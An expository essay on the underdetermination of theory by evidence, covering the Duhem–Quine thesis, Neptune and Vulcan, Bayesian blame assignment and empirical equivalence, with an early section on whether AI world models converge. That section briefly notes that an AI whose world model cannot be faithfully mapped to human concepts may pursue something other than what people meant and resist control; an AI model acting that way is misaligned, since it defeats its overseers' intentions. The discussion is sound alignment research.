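# The underdetermination of theory by evidence: how far it reaches and what it means for AI world models

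## What underdetermination is and why it matters for AI

The underdetermination of theory by evidence is a problem in the philosophy of science that arises whenever the evidence does not settle which of several beliefs or theories to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a textbook example. Someone spends ten dollars on a mix of apples and oranges, with apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. The total rules out six oranges, which would cost twelve dollars, but it fits four combinations: one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. The total alone is not enough to determine which of these the person bought.

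Here a second fact, the number of pieces of fruit, is enough to identify the basket, because the four baskets hold nine, eight, seven and six pieces.

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph. Suppose a quantity y has the values 0, 1 and 2 when x is 0, 1 and 2. The straight line y = x fits all three points, and so does every curve of the form y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), for any number c, because the added term is zero at each measured point. At x = 3, the line gives 3 and the curve with c = 1 gives 9. Measuring 3 there rules out every curve in this family except the line. But every curve of the form y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits all four points, and these curves differ at x = 4, where the line gives 4 and the curve with c = 1 gives 28. The same construction works for any finite number of points. A measurement at a well-chosen point can distinguish any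 two curves, and each new measurement rules out infinitely many, but infinitely many others still fit the data.

Underdetermination can also arise without numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, using an invented word, "schmelicious", for anything that is delicious if made and eaten before 2028 and inedible if made or eaten later. Every good donut so far fits "all donuts are delicious" and "all donuts are schmelicious" equally well, but the two generalizations lead to very different predictions for 2028. Physicists and biologists rarely arrive at a fundamental theory by drawing a curve through dots, so the graph illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often scientists face it.

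### The forms of the problem

Underdetermination refers to two different difficulties. One of them, *holist underdetermination*, appears when a prediction fails. Suppose a shopper is sure that the basket holds two oranges and six apples, predicts a bill of ten dollars, and gets a bill of eleven. The shopper may have miscounted, but the prediction also assumed that the listed prices were right and the till was working, and either assumption could be false. Philosophers call such background assumptions *auxiliary hypotheses*. A theory yields a prediction only together with them, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. The same is true in laboratory science, where nobody can test a claim about what one gene does to an organism without assuming a good deal about what the other genes are doing. The French physicist Pierre Duhem set out this difficulty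 early in the twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge.

In *contrastive underdetermination*, the same evidence supports two or more incompatible theories equally, or nearly so. This can arise without a failed prediction. Suppose children who play violent video games are also more aggressive in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both. The correlation by itself fits all three explanations.

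More data could help there, for example from an experiment that assigned games to children at random. In other cases it could not, because the rivals are *empirically equivalent*, meaning that they make the same predictions about everything observable. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the example of Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, which give identical predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity. Newton believed it was at rest. A follower who believed it was drifting would contradict him, but no observation could show which of them was right. The contradiction matters because, as Tulodziecki points out in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, two "theories" that were logically compatible might just be variants of each other, with no real difference between them about what the world is like.

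Underdetermination can be transient or permanent. *Transient underdetermination* holds only relative to the evidence in hand, so later evidence could end it. In the seventeenth century, the particle and wave theories of light both explained refraction, and the tie lasted until the "white spot" experiment of the early nineteenth century showed a bright point in the middle of a round object's shadow. No obtainable evidence could end *permanent underdetermination*, as with Newton's drifting universe. Quantum mechanics may supply a less artificial case. A particle cannot have a precise position and a precise momentum at the same time on the orthodox interpretation, but it always has both on David Bohm's. Psillos (2005), in *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis*, counts these as different theories with the same observable consequences.

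### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that evidence underdetermines theory can mean something nearly everyone accepts, or something very few philosophers would defend when pressed. Much of the dispute arises because people switch between these two meanings.

The weak claim concerns deductive logic. For any finite body of evidence, there are indefinitely many theories that contradict one another but each logically entail that evidence, as the curves above do. Larry Laudan accepts this in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), though he criticizes inflated uses of the idea at length. The weak claim implies that nobody can prove a theory from data, which will not alarm anyone who already thinks that good reasons can fall short of proof.

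The strong claim is that no rational method picks a theory, even if we add every respectable principle of induction and explanation to deductive logic. Laudan separates two versions. On the *nonuniqueness* version, every theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports just as well. On the *egalitarian* version, the evidence supports all the rivals equally, so it would support a flat earth as well as a round one. He charges that writers who draw dramatic conclusions about science need the egalitarian version, but retreat to the truism about deduction when challenged.

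The slide is easy to make because "fits the evidence" can mean several things. A theory can be logically consistent with an observation without entailing it, and it can entail an observation that doesn't support it. An elaborate enough story about a faked moon landing entails the photographs, the astronauts' testimony and the rock samples, but as Tulodziecki says of such stories, the evidence still decisively favors the other side.

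Bayes's rule shows exactly how a theory's fit with the evidence differs from how much we should believe it. The odds between two theories after some evidence arrives equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the probability of that evidence on the first theory divided by its probability on the second. When both theories predict the evidence equally well, this ratio is 1, so someone who started at nine to one in favour of the first theory stays at nine to one rather than moving to even odds. Any difference between the theories' probabilities then comes from their *priors*, the probabilities they had before the evidence was taken into account. Psillos locates the serious version of the problem in these priors. If they express only taste, the strong claim holds after all for theories that fit equally well.

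Quine's defenders can also reply to Laudan that, on Quine's view, the rules of good reasoning are themselves among our beliefs, and experience can in principle lead us to revise them too. Relying on those rules to settle the choice between theories therefore assumes what Quine questioned. This reply prevents a quick dismissal of Quine, but it doesn't show that any particular pair of theories is equally well supported, which a defender of the strong claim still has to show.

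The underdetermination of scientific theories is a narrower problem than the old worry about whether we know anything. It requires rival theories that accept everyday objects and ordinary induction but disagree about what lies behind the observations. Descartes imagined an all-powerful demon who feeds a person false experiences. This is also a case of underdetermination, since the experiences would be the same with or without the demon. But the demon threatens belief in the kitchen table as much as belief in the electron, so an argument that relies on it doesn't show any special weakness in scientific theories. The same is true of the blanket claim that evidence never makes any theory probable, which Psillos treats as scepticism about induction under another name.

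### The expectation that AI systems will converge

A *world model* is the internal structure a system uses to represent how its environment works. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, formalizes it as a probability distribution relating hidden states of the world to the observations they produce, together with a rule for how the state changes when the system acts. The hidden state is a *latent variable*, a quantity the system does not observe but uses to explain or predict its observations. A modern AI system learns its world model in training, from finite data, so the question about curves and points arises here too.

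Many people who work on AI expect *convergence*, meaning that capable AI systems trained on the same world will form the same world model, or at least models that can be translated into one another. Two well-known versions of this expectation are the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about concepts, and the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is about the internal representations of large trained networks. According to *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), many theories of intelligence and alignment implicitly assume that agents with enough observations and correct inference should reach the same answer.

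The fruit bill shows when one model is just a translation of another. Suppose oranges cost two dollars and apples one, and two programs forecast a household's weekly bill. They see only past bills, which are always ten dollars. The first program's model contains four oranges and two apples. Storing "six pieces, ten dollars in all" instead would be a harmless variation, because at these prices each description can be worked out from the other. The second program's model contains one orange and eight apples. It forecasts every bill as well as the first but describes a different basket. If the price of an orange rises to three dollars, the first program will forecast fourteen dollars and the second eleven.

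That disagreement was transient, since a price change exposed it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) pose the harder case, which they trace to Quine. Two agents agree on every prediction about some set of observations but use different latent variables to generate those predictions. Levine asks whether the internal variables of two such models must be translatable into one another, or whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that ours cannot express.

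The modest nonuniqueness claim, that a good theory might have one equally good rival, matters more for this question than it did for Laudan, who thought it harmless to scientific method. One rival is enough to keep two AI systems from converging, if one learns the theory and the other learns the rival.

Learners may still converge despite underdetermination, because they may share an *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others that fit its data equally well. If a set of points lies on a straight line, a hundred programs built to draw the lowest-degree curve through them will all draw that line. Other curves fit the points too, so the programs' agreement is no sign that the line is correct. This difference between agreement and correctness also separates two readings of the convergence claim in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren,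 2026). On the modest reading, models arrive at a shared statistical account of whatever generates their observations. On the stronger reading, they recover the structure of reality itself, as "convergent realists" in the philosophy of science believe successful theories progressively do.

A rival view is that there can be more than one good world model. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that a system represents what matters for its own senses and goals. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is but doesn't need to simulate the prey's particles. On this view, models overlap where the demands on them overlap, and several models can be equally good where those demands differ.

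### What depends on it

The practical aim is to interpret AI systems and instruct them. Shared concepts would be enough for that even if they were mistaken, since two people who share a mistaken concept can still understand each other. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave two reasons to care whether many kinds of mind settle on similar concepts. If they do, people can hope to look inside a neural network and recognize what they find. His second reason was that people mostly value everyday objects such as trees and windows, rather than fluctuations in quantum fields, so a goal that reflects human values has to be stated in terms of such objects.

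In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc describes mathematically how an agent that replaces its model of the world can carry its goal over to the new model. The agent's utility function U scores each state of the old model but does not apply to the states of the new one. The agent therefore needs a map φ from each state s of the new model to a state of the old one, so that it can score s as U(φ(s)). A person who wants to give an AI a goal needs the same kind of map, from the states of the AI's model to human concepts. If every available map distorts those concepts, the AI will pursue something other than what the person meant, even if it predicts the world perfectly.

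If AIs' world models fail to converge, good behaviour would also be weaker evidence of how an AI will act in new situations. People could watch either fruit program for years without learning what it would forecast after the price change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes the general point that an observer can only partly predict an AI's actions in new environments from its past behaviour, because the observer does not know its world model and different models can make different actions optimal.

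People disagree widely about how likely this is and how bad it would be. *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that machines have concepts people lack, that even the concepts that seem shared would differ on close inspection, and that people should coin new words for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that such systems will think in concepts utterly alien to ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gave that view perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically right. He added that if human concepts can't be faithfully translated into an AI's terms, almost every technical plan for controlling it fails, including plans that only ask it to follow instructions.

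Yudkowsky's reply was less absolute than the slogan. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of the electron inside an AI. He expects AI and human concepts to match less well when they concern what one can do with things, and even less well when they depend on the thinker's own workings, as "easy to understand" does. He places human values in that last group. He also said that more of his disagreement with Wentworth probably came from his doubt that current training methods can reliably give an AI a chosen goal, even when a good translation of that goal exists.

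## The Duhem–Quine thesis and what a failed prediction refutes

Holist underdetermination rests on simple logic. Suppose the hypothesis under test, H, and the auxiliary hypotheses, A, together entail an observation O. If O does not occur, then only H is false, only A is false, or both are false.

In practice, A is a long list of auxiliary assumptions. One hypothesis and nine auxiliaries, for example, can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and the failed prediction rules out only the combination in which all ten are true.

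Philosophers call this point, along with some much bolder claims that grew out of it, the Duhem–Quine thesis. Despite the joint name, Duhem held only that a failed prediction doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is false. Quine added that we can always keep any belief we like by revising others.

### Duhem and the speed of light in water

Duhem argues in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, taken from his 1906 book, that physicists cannot read an instrument without trusting the theory of how it works, so every measurement already relies on a body of physics. When something goes wrong, a physicist is more like a doctor, who has to guess where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body, than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

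Duhem's main example is an experiment that many physicists thought had settled what light is. On Newton's emission theory, light consists of tiny projectiles, and it bends on entering water because the water exerts forces on them. The theory implied that the refractive index for light passing from air into water equals its speed in water divided by its speed in air. That index is greater than one, so light should travel faster in water. On the rival wave theory it should travel more slowly. François Arago proposed comparing the two speeds, and Léon Foucault did so in the mid-nineteenth century with a rotating mirror. His apparatus produced a colourless spot of light and a greenish one. The greenish spot would have appeared to the left of the colourless one if light were faster in water. It appeared to the right, which meant that light was faster in air.

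Arago took such a result to refute the claim that light consists of projectiles. Duhem replied that it refuted only Newton's system of optics as a whole, which also included assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles. A physicist could keep the projectiles and change the forces. Duhem was confident that physicists could have built an emission theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble, but he didn't build one himself.

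Duhem also gave a better-documented example of a hypothesis being rescued by changing an auxiliary assumption. The physicist F. E. Neumann held that the vibration in a ray of polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener deduced that, if so, two beams crossing at a certain angle should produce alternating light and dark bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness measures the average kinetic energy of the vibrating medium. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis fits the result if brightness measures the medium's potential energy instead.

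Duhem concluded that physics has no "crucial experiments", meaning experiments that prove one of two theories by refuting the other. Foucault's experiment compared two whole systems of hypotheses. Even if it had refuted the specific hypothesis that light consists of projectiles, it would not have proved the wave theory, since light might be something nobody had yet imagined.

Duhem thought scientists come to agree on what to give up through "good sense", meaning reasonable judgment that logic does not dictate. He described a cautious physicist who keeps the fundamental hypotheses and adds corrections, and a bold one who replaces the foundations. Neither can accuse the other of a logical error, though one of them may be acting foolishly. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the emission theory of light for years by adding one hypothesis after another, then gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Logic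 did not force him to, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense. He admitted that good sense is vague, that people reach it at different times, and that vanity can interfere with it. His account describes how the dispute over light ended, but it does not provide a rule for settling later disputes.

Duhem limited his argument to physics. He thought a physiologist could test a hypothesis more directly, for example by cutting a nerve root to see whether the animal loses movement, but he conceded that a physiologist who uses a thermometer also relies on theories from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* reports that some of his contemporaries extended his analysis to history and theology, but that he declined to follow them.

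### Quine's extension to all belief

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, removed the limit. He described all our beliefs, from geography to mathematics and logic, as one fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the fabric, we have to change some belief, but we have a good deal of choice about which. He was attacking the idea that each statement has its own set of experiences that would count for or against it, and the related idea that some statements are "analytic", or true by virtue of their meaning whatever happens.

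Suppose a person believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, goes there, and sees none. The obvious response is to drop the belief, but the person could instead decide that this is not Elm Street, that brick doesn't look the way they thought, or that they are hallucinating. Quine argued that any statement can be held true "come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere in our beliefs. By the same reasoning, no statement is safe from revision, not even the laws of logic. Some writers had proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, on which every statement is either true or false. Quine saw no difference in principle between that proposal and replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's.

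Quine thought some of these revisions were more sensible than others. People prefer to change their existing beliefs as little as possible and to keep the whole system simple, and he thought that revising beliefs rationally meant following these preferences. In a later book with J. S. Ullian, which Carrier quotes in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, he added that saving a hypothesis no matter what "sometimes" requires "madness".

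In 1951 Quine claimed that only science as a whole can be tested against experience. He later called this needlessly strong, since a cluster of sentences can be tested if it is large enough to imply something observable. Many readers take this as a retreat, but Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, argues that it was only a change of emphasis. On either reading, the cluster usually contains more than one statement, so a failed prediction doesn't show which one is false.

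The claim that any statement can be saved after a failed prediction is much stronger than the claim that the failure doesn't show which statement is false. As Carrier points out, Duhem's argument requires only that a theory can be repaired in more than one way. Quine's requires that every statement can be kept by some repair. If such repairs always exist, they also produce rival systems that fit the same observations.

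### Neptune and Vulcan

Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers had to choose whether to blame Newton's laws or an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and over the following decades the planet strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. The prediction also assumed that the solar system had only seven planets. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's laws, dropped that assumption, and each calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's position, as *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* recounts.

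Mercury was the other case. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier found that it was moving 38 arcseconds per century more than the pull of the known planets could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Simon Newcomb raised the figure to almost 43 in 1882. Le Verrier considered blaming the observations but could not believe that such experienced observers had made errors that large, according to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017). He proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which he named Vulcan. That December an amateur astronomer, Dr Lescarbault, wrote to him about what seemed to be a planet crossing the face of the Sun. Le Verrier examined Lescarbault's instruments closely, was persuaded, and took the news to the Academy of Sciences in January 1860. He kept searching for Vulcan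 but never found it, because the planet did not exist.

Other astronomers looked for additional matter near the Sun or tried changing the law of gravitation. In 1915 Einstein explained the shift with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory.

Astronomers could not have told the two cases apart in advance by logic alone. If anything, the discovery of Neptune gave them an excellent reason to posit an unseen planet again, so Duhem's good sense would have led them to look for Vulcan. With Mercury, Newton's theory was false and the assumption that no unknown planet was disturbing the orbit was true. Both were false in the case of Uranus, although the error in Newton's theory did not matter there, so discovering Neptune did not show that the theory was true.

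The astronomers could test the new auxiliary separately by pointing a telescope at the place where the planet should be. But a failed search is itself a failed prediction, and someone can blame it on the Sun's glare or poor timing. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) concludes from a calculation using the record of those searches that no single planet could have produced the anomaly. The calculation does not rule out a heavy enough belt of asteroids.

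### Whether any belief can be saved

Le Verrier assumed that some arrangement of unseen matter would save Newton's theory. In the early 1960s, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that we can't assume in general that such a rescue exists. Saving H in the way Quine's claim requires takes an alternative set of auxiliaries, A′, that together with H entails not-O, the observation that contradicted the prediction. Grünbaum pointed out that logic does not guarantee a non-trivial A′, so someone has to find one in each case, as Poincaré did for Neumann.

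The word "non-trivial" is essential because we can always let A′ be the statement "if H is true, then not-O", which together with H entails what happened. But this doesn't explain the observation, since we could write such a statement for any hypothesis and any result. Another trivial method is to change what the words mean. In Grünbaum's example, someone believes that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans and then watches people drink it happily. The believer can save the sentence by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic, but only by giving up the original belief.

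So Grünbaum argued that Quine's claim is either trivially true or unproven. Quine accepted the trivial reading, writing in a 1962 letter that Verhaegh quotes that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial" and that he had never put it forward as interesting in itself. Changes of meaning didn't trouble him either, because he doubted that we can sharply separate them from changes of belief about the facts. The concession doesn't affect Duhem's thesis, since Duhem never said that a rescue always exists. But it removes the support that the slogan "come what may" seemed to give to the view that evidence puts no real limit on theory.

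Laudan instead asked what "can" means in the slogan. People can keep believing something despite overwhelming evidence, but that shows only that people can be stubborn. If the slogan means that holding on would always be rational, Laudan found no argument for it in Quine's paper. At most, Quine had shown the weakness of one rule, "reject any theory with a known counterexample", and scientists use many others.

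We can always make a theory logically consistent with a contrary result by deleting the auxiliary assumptions that led to the failed prediction. A Newtonian could have dropped all assumptions about other matter near Mercury. The theory would then have been consistent with the observed orbit, but also with many others, so it would no longer have predicted Mercury's path. As Laudan says, we also lose the successful explanations that relied on the deleted auxiliaries, along with the evidence those successes provided. Even if somebody finds a replacement auxiliary that lets the theory entail the result, we still need a reason to prefer the repaired system to one that drops the theory.

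Elliott Sober made a related objection using an everyday example. When a woman takes a pregnancy test, the prediction depends on the test being reliable. But whatever the result, she has no reason to change her view of how reliable such tests are, because other studies have established that. She might suspect a false positive on this occasion without doubting the tests' general reliability. Verhaegh replies on Quine's behalf that this describes which revision is reasonable, while the thesis is only about which revisions logic permits. The reply is fair, but on that reading the thesis asserts little.

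A better reply from Quine's defenders is that Laudan's rules of good reasoning are themselves open to revision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who makes a strange revision can also adopt rules that justify it, and each system of beliefs will probably look reasonable by its own standards. We cannot compare the two systems without relying on some of our own beliefs.

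In practice, though, a rule that let astronomers keep the Vulcan hypothesis after decades of failed searches would also have let them excuse the failures of Newton's rivals, and nobody was proposing to do astronomy that way. The reply also doesn't support sociologists of science who hold that political or career interests decide what scientists give up, because when evidence and logic don't settle that choice, it takes historical work to find out what did.

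### Assigning blame with probabilities

When a prediction fails, Bayes's rule can show how much to lower confidence in each assumption behind it, not only that at least one is false. In a 1979 paper and in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), the philosopher Jon Dorling applied the rule to a puzzle about the Moon, which appeared to be gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers celebrated. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected version no longer matched the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. Dorling argued that their response was rational, even though it looks dogmatic.

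Let H be Newton's theory, and let A be the assumption that nothing disturbs the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Tidal friction could make A false, because if it slows the Earth's spin, days get longer and the Moon seems to move faster when we time it in days. Dorling gave H a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, and treated them as independent. The table shows how probable the observed result is under each combination of H and A being true or false. Multiplying that probability by the combination's prior gives the joint probability, and dividing this by the sum of the joint probabilities, 0.02006, gives the combination's probability after the failed prediction.

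| Combination | Prior | Probability of the result | Joint probability | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only H true | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| Only A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to about 0.897, while the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to about 0.003. Nearly all the blame lands on A.

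The 0.05 is Dorling's estimate of the chance that an unknown disturbance would have the right direction and come within about 10 percent of the right size. He got the 0.001 by multiplying the same 0.05 by about 2 percent. The 2 percent is his estimate of how much of the credence astronomers gave to Newton's rivals went to theories under which the Moon would speed up in roughly this way.

Newton's theory, H, survives because its rivals did no better at explaining the result. It doesn't need to start out more probable than A. When Dorling swapped the priors, setting H at 0.6 and A at 0.9, H fell only to 0.56 and A dropped to 0.067. The precision of the measurement doesn't matter either, because multiplying all the nonzero likelihoods by the same number leaves the final column unchanged.

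The verdict changes if an astronomer favours a rival theory that predicts the observed motion well, and so replaces 0.001 with 0.5. The joint probability for "only A true" becomes 0.03, and the total becomes 0.05. H now falls to 0.36, while A stays at 0.6. Something like this happened with Mercury once general relativity predicted the size of the shift. Dorling thought this was the usual situation in the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose, as plenty of rival theories had led people to expect.

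So two people can agree on Bayes's rule, the priors and the observation, and still blame different assumptions because they disagree about how well the rivals predict the result. Critics have also doubted whether such reconstructions explain anything. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, discusses the Bayesian claim to have solved Duhem's problem, and Hartmann (2024) recalls her nickname for the solution, "Dorling's Homework Problem". Anyone who already knows which assumption the astronomers gave up can look for numbers that make it the one to blame. Dorling's defence was that his result survives large changes in the numbers. For instance, raising the rivals' share from 2 to 10 percent still leaves the probability of H at about 0.89. That answers the worry about fine-tuning for the Moon, but it doesn't help where scientists disagree about the likelihoods.

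The purely logical argument does not depend on such numbers, so it applies to every failed prediction that relied on more than one assumption. For the same reason, it cannot show how often or for how long the blame stays in doubt. The logic of H, A and O is the same for Mercury and Neptune, but Mercury's anomaly went unexplained for 56 years until Einstein explained it, whereas astronomers found Neptune in the same year that Le Verrier predicted its position. To show that a choice will stay open permanently, one would have to produce the competing systems and show that no further observation could decide between them.

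## Whether every theory has an empirically equivalent rival

Producing permanent rivals one theory at a time would be slow work. Some philosophers think it is unnecessary, because they believe that every theory has such a rival. Their argument has three steps:

1. Every theory has at least one empirically equivalent rival that contradicts it.
2. All possible evidence supports empirically equivalent theories equally.
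3. So evidence never gives us good reason to believe a theory rather than its rival, and we should not believe either.

Step 1 is the equivalence premise, and step 2 is the support premise. The argument targets scientific realists, who think we have good reason to believe that our best theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about electrons and other things nobody can see. Anti-realists think the success of those theories justifies believing only their claims about observable things.

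There are two general ways to defend the equivalence premise. Andre Kukla and others offer recipes for constructing an empirically equivalent rival to any theory. One such rival is the claim that all the theory's observable predictions are true but the theory itself is false. The other defence relies on auxiliary hypotheses. If an experiment favours one theory over another, a defender of the second can change its auxiliaries until both theories make the same predictions again.

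Changing auxiliary assumptions gives too weak a result to show that every theory has an empirically equivalent rival. In *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, Worrall (2009) distinguishes fitting the same data from sharing every observable consequence. He accepts that Duhem showed how to build a rival that fits the data in hand, but sees no reason to think that the data support the rival equally well.

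### Whether equivalence lasts

In 1991 Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked both premises in a paper that much of the later debate responds to. Their case against the equivalence premise uses three claims that few people dispute: what scientists can observe depends on their instruments, deriving predictions from a theory usually takes auxiliary hypotheses, and scientists drop some auxiliary hypotheses and add others over time. *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (Singh, 2022) sets out this case step by step.

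A theory's observable consequences therefore also change. The claim that continents have drifted yields a prediction about the magnetism of old rocks only when geologists add that iron-bearing rock keeps a record of the magnetic field in which it formed. So two theories may share all their observable consequences today and differ later, when somebody discovers a new auxiliary assumption or builds a new instrument.

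Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, imagine someone adding to standard particle physics the claim that an undetectable dragon lives in a certain garage. The enlarged theory makes the same predictions as the original, but this doesn't make the added claim meaningless, because scientists a century from now might invent an instrument that can test it. A more realistic case is absolute velocity, which Einstein removed from physics but which Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics requires. If physicists came to accept Bohm's interpretation, they might have good reason to bring absolute velocity back.

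Whether Laudan and Leplin's argument succeeds depends on which conclusion they meant to draw. Frost-Arnold and Magnus take them to say that no two theories are ever empirically equivalent, while Singh notes a tension between that claim and the weaker one that equivalence is always open to revision. Only the weaker claim follows, since the fact that two theories could stop being equivalent doesn't show that they will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laudan and Leplin accepted that we could have good reason to think a particular theory has an empirically equivalent rival, but insisted that someone has to show this case by case.

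Defenders of the argument can accept that equivalence is temporary and reply that a theory doesn't need the same rival forever. An experiment in 1950 might refute the equivalent rival a theory had in 1900, but by then the theory could have another. Whenever anyone asks whether to believe the theory, the evidence would fit some rival equally well. Similarly, a new data point rules out some of the curves that fit the earlier points, but other curves still fit them all.

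It can be proved that some rival curve always remains, but a defender needs some other reason to expect a new rival to a scientific theory each time. Tulodziecki suggests that repairing the losing theory's auxiliary assumptions after every defeat would produce an endless series of temporary ties, which is permanent underdetermination for practical purposes. This assumes that a suitable repair always exists, and Grünbaum denied that logic could guarantee one. It also assumes that a theory patched after each failure is as credible as one that predicted the results in advance, so it relies on the support premise.

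### Whether equal predictions mean equal support

Laudan and Leplin argued that even permanent equivalence would not make two theories equally credible, because evidence can support a hypothesis that doesn't entail it. For instance, the theory of continental drift implies both that each region once had a different climate and that the magnetism of its old rocks points in a different direction from that of its recent ones. Measurements of the rocks' magnetism support the theory, and through it the claim about climate, which by itself implies nothing about magnetism.

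Evidence can break a tie between two hypotheses by supporting a more general theory that favors one of them. Suppose a company sells a sealed music box that nobody can see into and whose mechanism crumbles if anyone opens it. One hypothesis is that a spring drives the box, and the other is that a magnet does. Both predict the same tune, and no test on the box can tell them apart. A customer considers three theories about the company equally likely: it uses springs in all its products, it uses magnets in all of them, or it tosses a coin to choose between the two for each product. The box is then as likely to contain a spring as a magnet.

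The company also sells a see-through music box, and the customer sees a spring inside it. This rules out "magnets in everything". It also makes "springs in everything" twice as probable as the coin toss, which would have produced a spring only half the time, so the two theories now have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The sealed box certainly contains a spring if the first theory is true and has an even chance of containing one if the second is true, so the probability of a spring is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. The spring hypothesis is now five times as probable as the magnet hypothesis, although neither entails anything about see-through boxes.

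Tulodziecki reports that Samir Okasha objected in 1997 that Laudan and Leplin relied on incompatible principles about evidence. Their argument lets evidence for a claim support a theory that entails it, and lets evidence for a theory support the theory's other consequences. If both principles always held, any observation would support any claim. For example, seeing a white swan supports "this swan is white". It would then also support "this swan is white and the Moon is made of cheese", which entails that the swan is white, and would therefore support "the Moon is made of cheese".

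The music-box calculation avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that evidence for one consequence of a theory always supports the theory and, through it, the theory's other consequences. The customer's theories about the company link the two boxes, so finding a spring in one makes a spring in the other more likely. Joining a claim about the Moon to a fact about a swan creates no such link. So Laudan and Leplin's point holds, but only where the more general theory makes one of its consequences evidence for another.

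A defender of the magnet hypothesis can still propose a general theory that the company puts springs in see-through boxes and magnets in sealed ones. This predicts the spring in the see-through box just as well as "springs in everything" does. If the customer considered the two theories equally likely beforehand, finding the spring would not favour either. Most people would consider the split arrangement less likely, but that judgment has to come from their priors, since both theories agree about everything the customer can ever see.

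Laudan and Leplin also argued that a hypothesis can entail a result that does not support it. In an example that Singh recounts, researchers make 1,000 boys read scripture regularly from the age of seven, and nine years later doctors confirm that all of them have reached puberty. The hypothesis that reading scripture brings on puberty entails this result. But the boys would have reached puberty anyway, so the result does not support the hypothesis.

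This does not break a tie between equivalent theories. To break the tie, the same result would have to support one theory more than the other. Deborah Mayo has argued that this can happen, since an experiment may be a severe test of one hypothesis and barely a test of another. A severe test is, roughly, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, think that Laudan and Leplin's reasoning is essentially correct but doesn't refute underdetermination, contrary to what Laudan and Leplin claimed. In their view, it shows that science has tools that may eventually break a tie between empirically equivalent theories. A new auxiliary assumption might separate the two, or a more general theory might support only one of them, but nothing guarantees that either will turn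 up. They came to this view partly by applying the argument to Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity. They conclude that such ties are ordinary problems for scientists to work on, rather than problems for the theory of knowledge.

### Total theories

Laudan and Leplin's arguments rely on science outside the two rival theories to supply new auxiliaries or a more general theory. Hoefer and Rosenberg (1994), in *Empirical Equivalence, Underdetermination, and Systems of the World*, reply that underdetermination is properly a claim about theories so comprehensive that nothing lies outside them. Such a "system of the world" accounts for every observation, past, present and future. It already contains all the auxiliaries, and no more general theory exists that could favour it over an equivalent rival. Ordinary scientific questions could then be underdetermined too. If two equivalent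 systems contained different theories of light, no evidence could show which theory was right.

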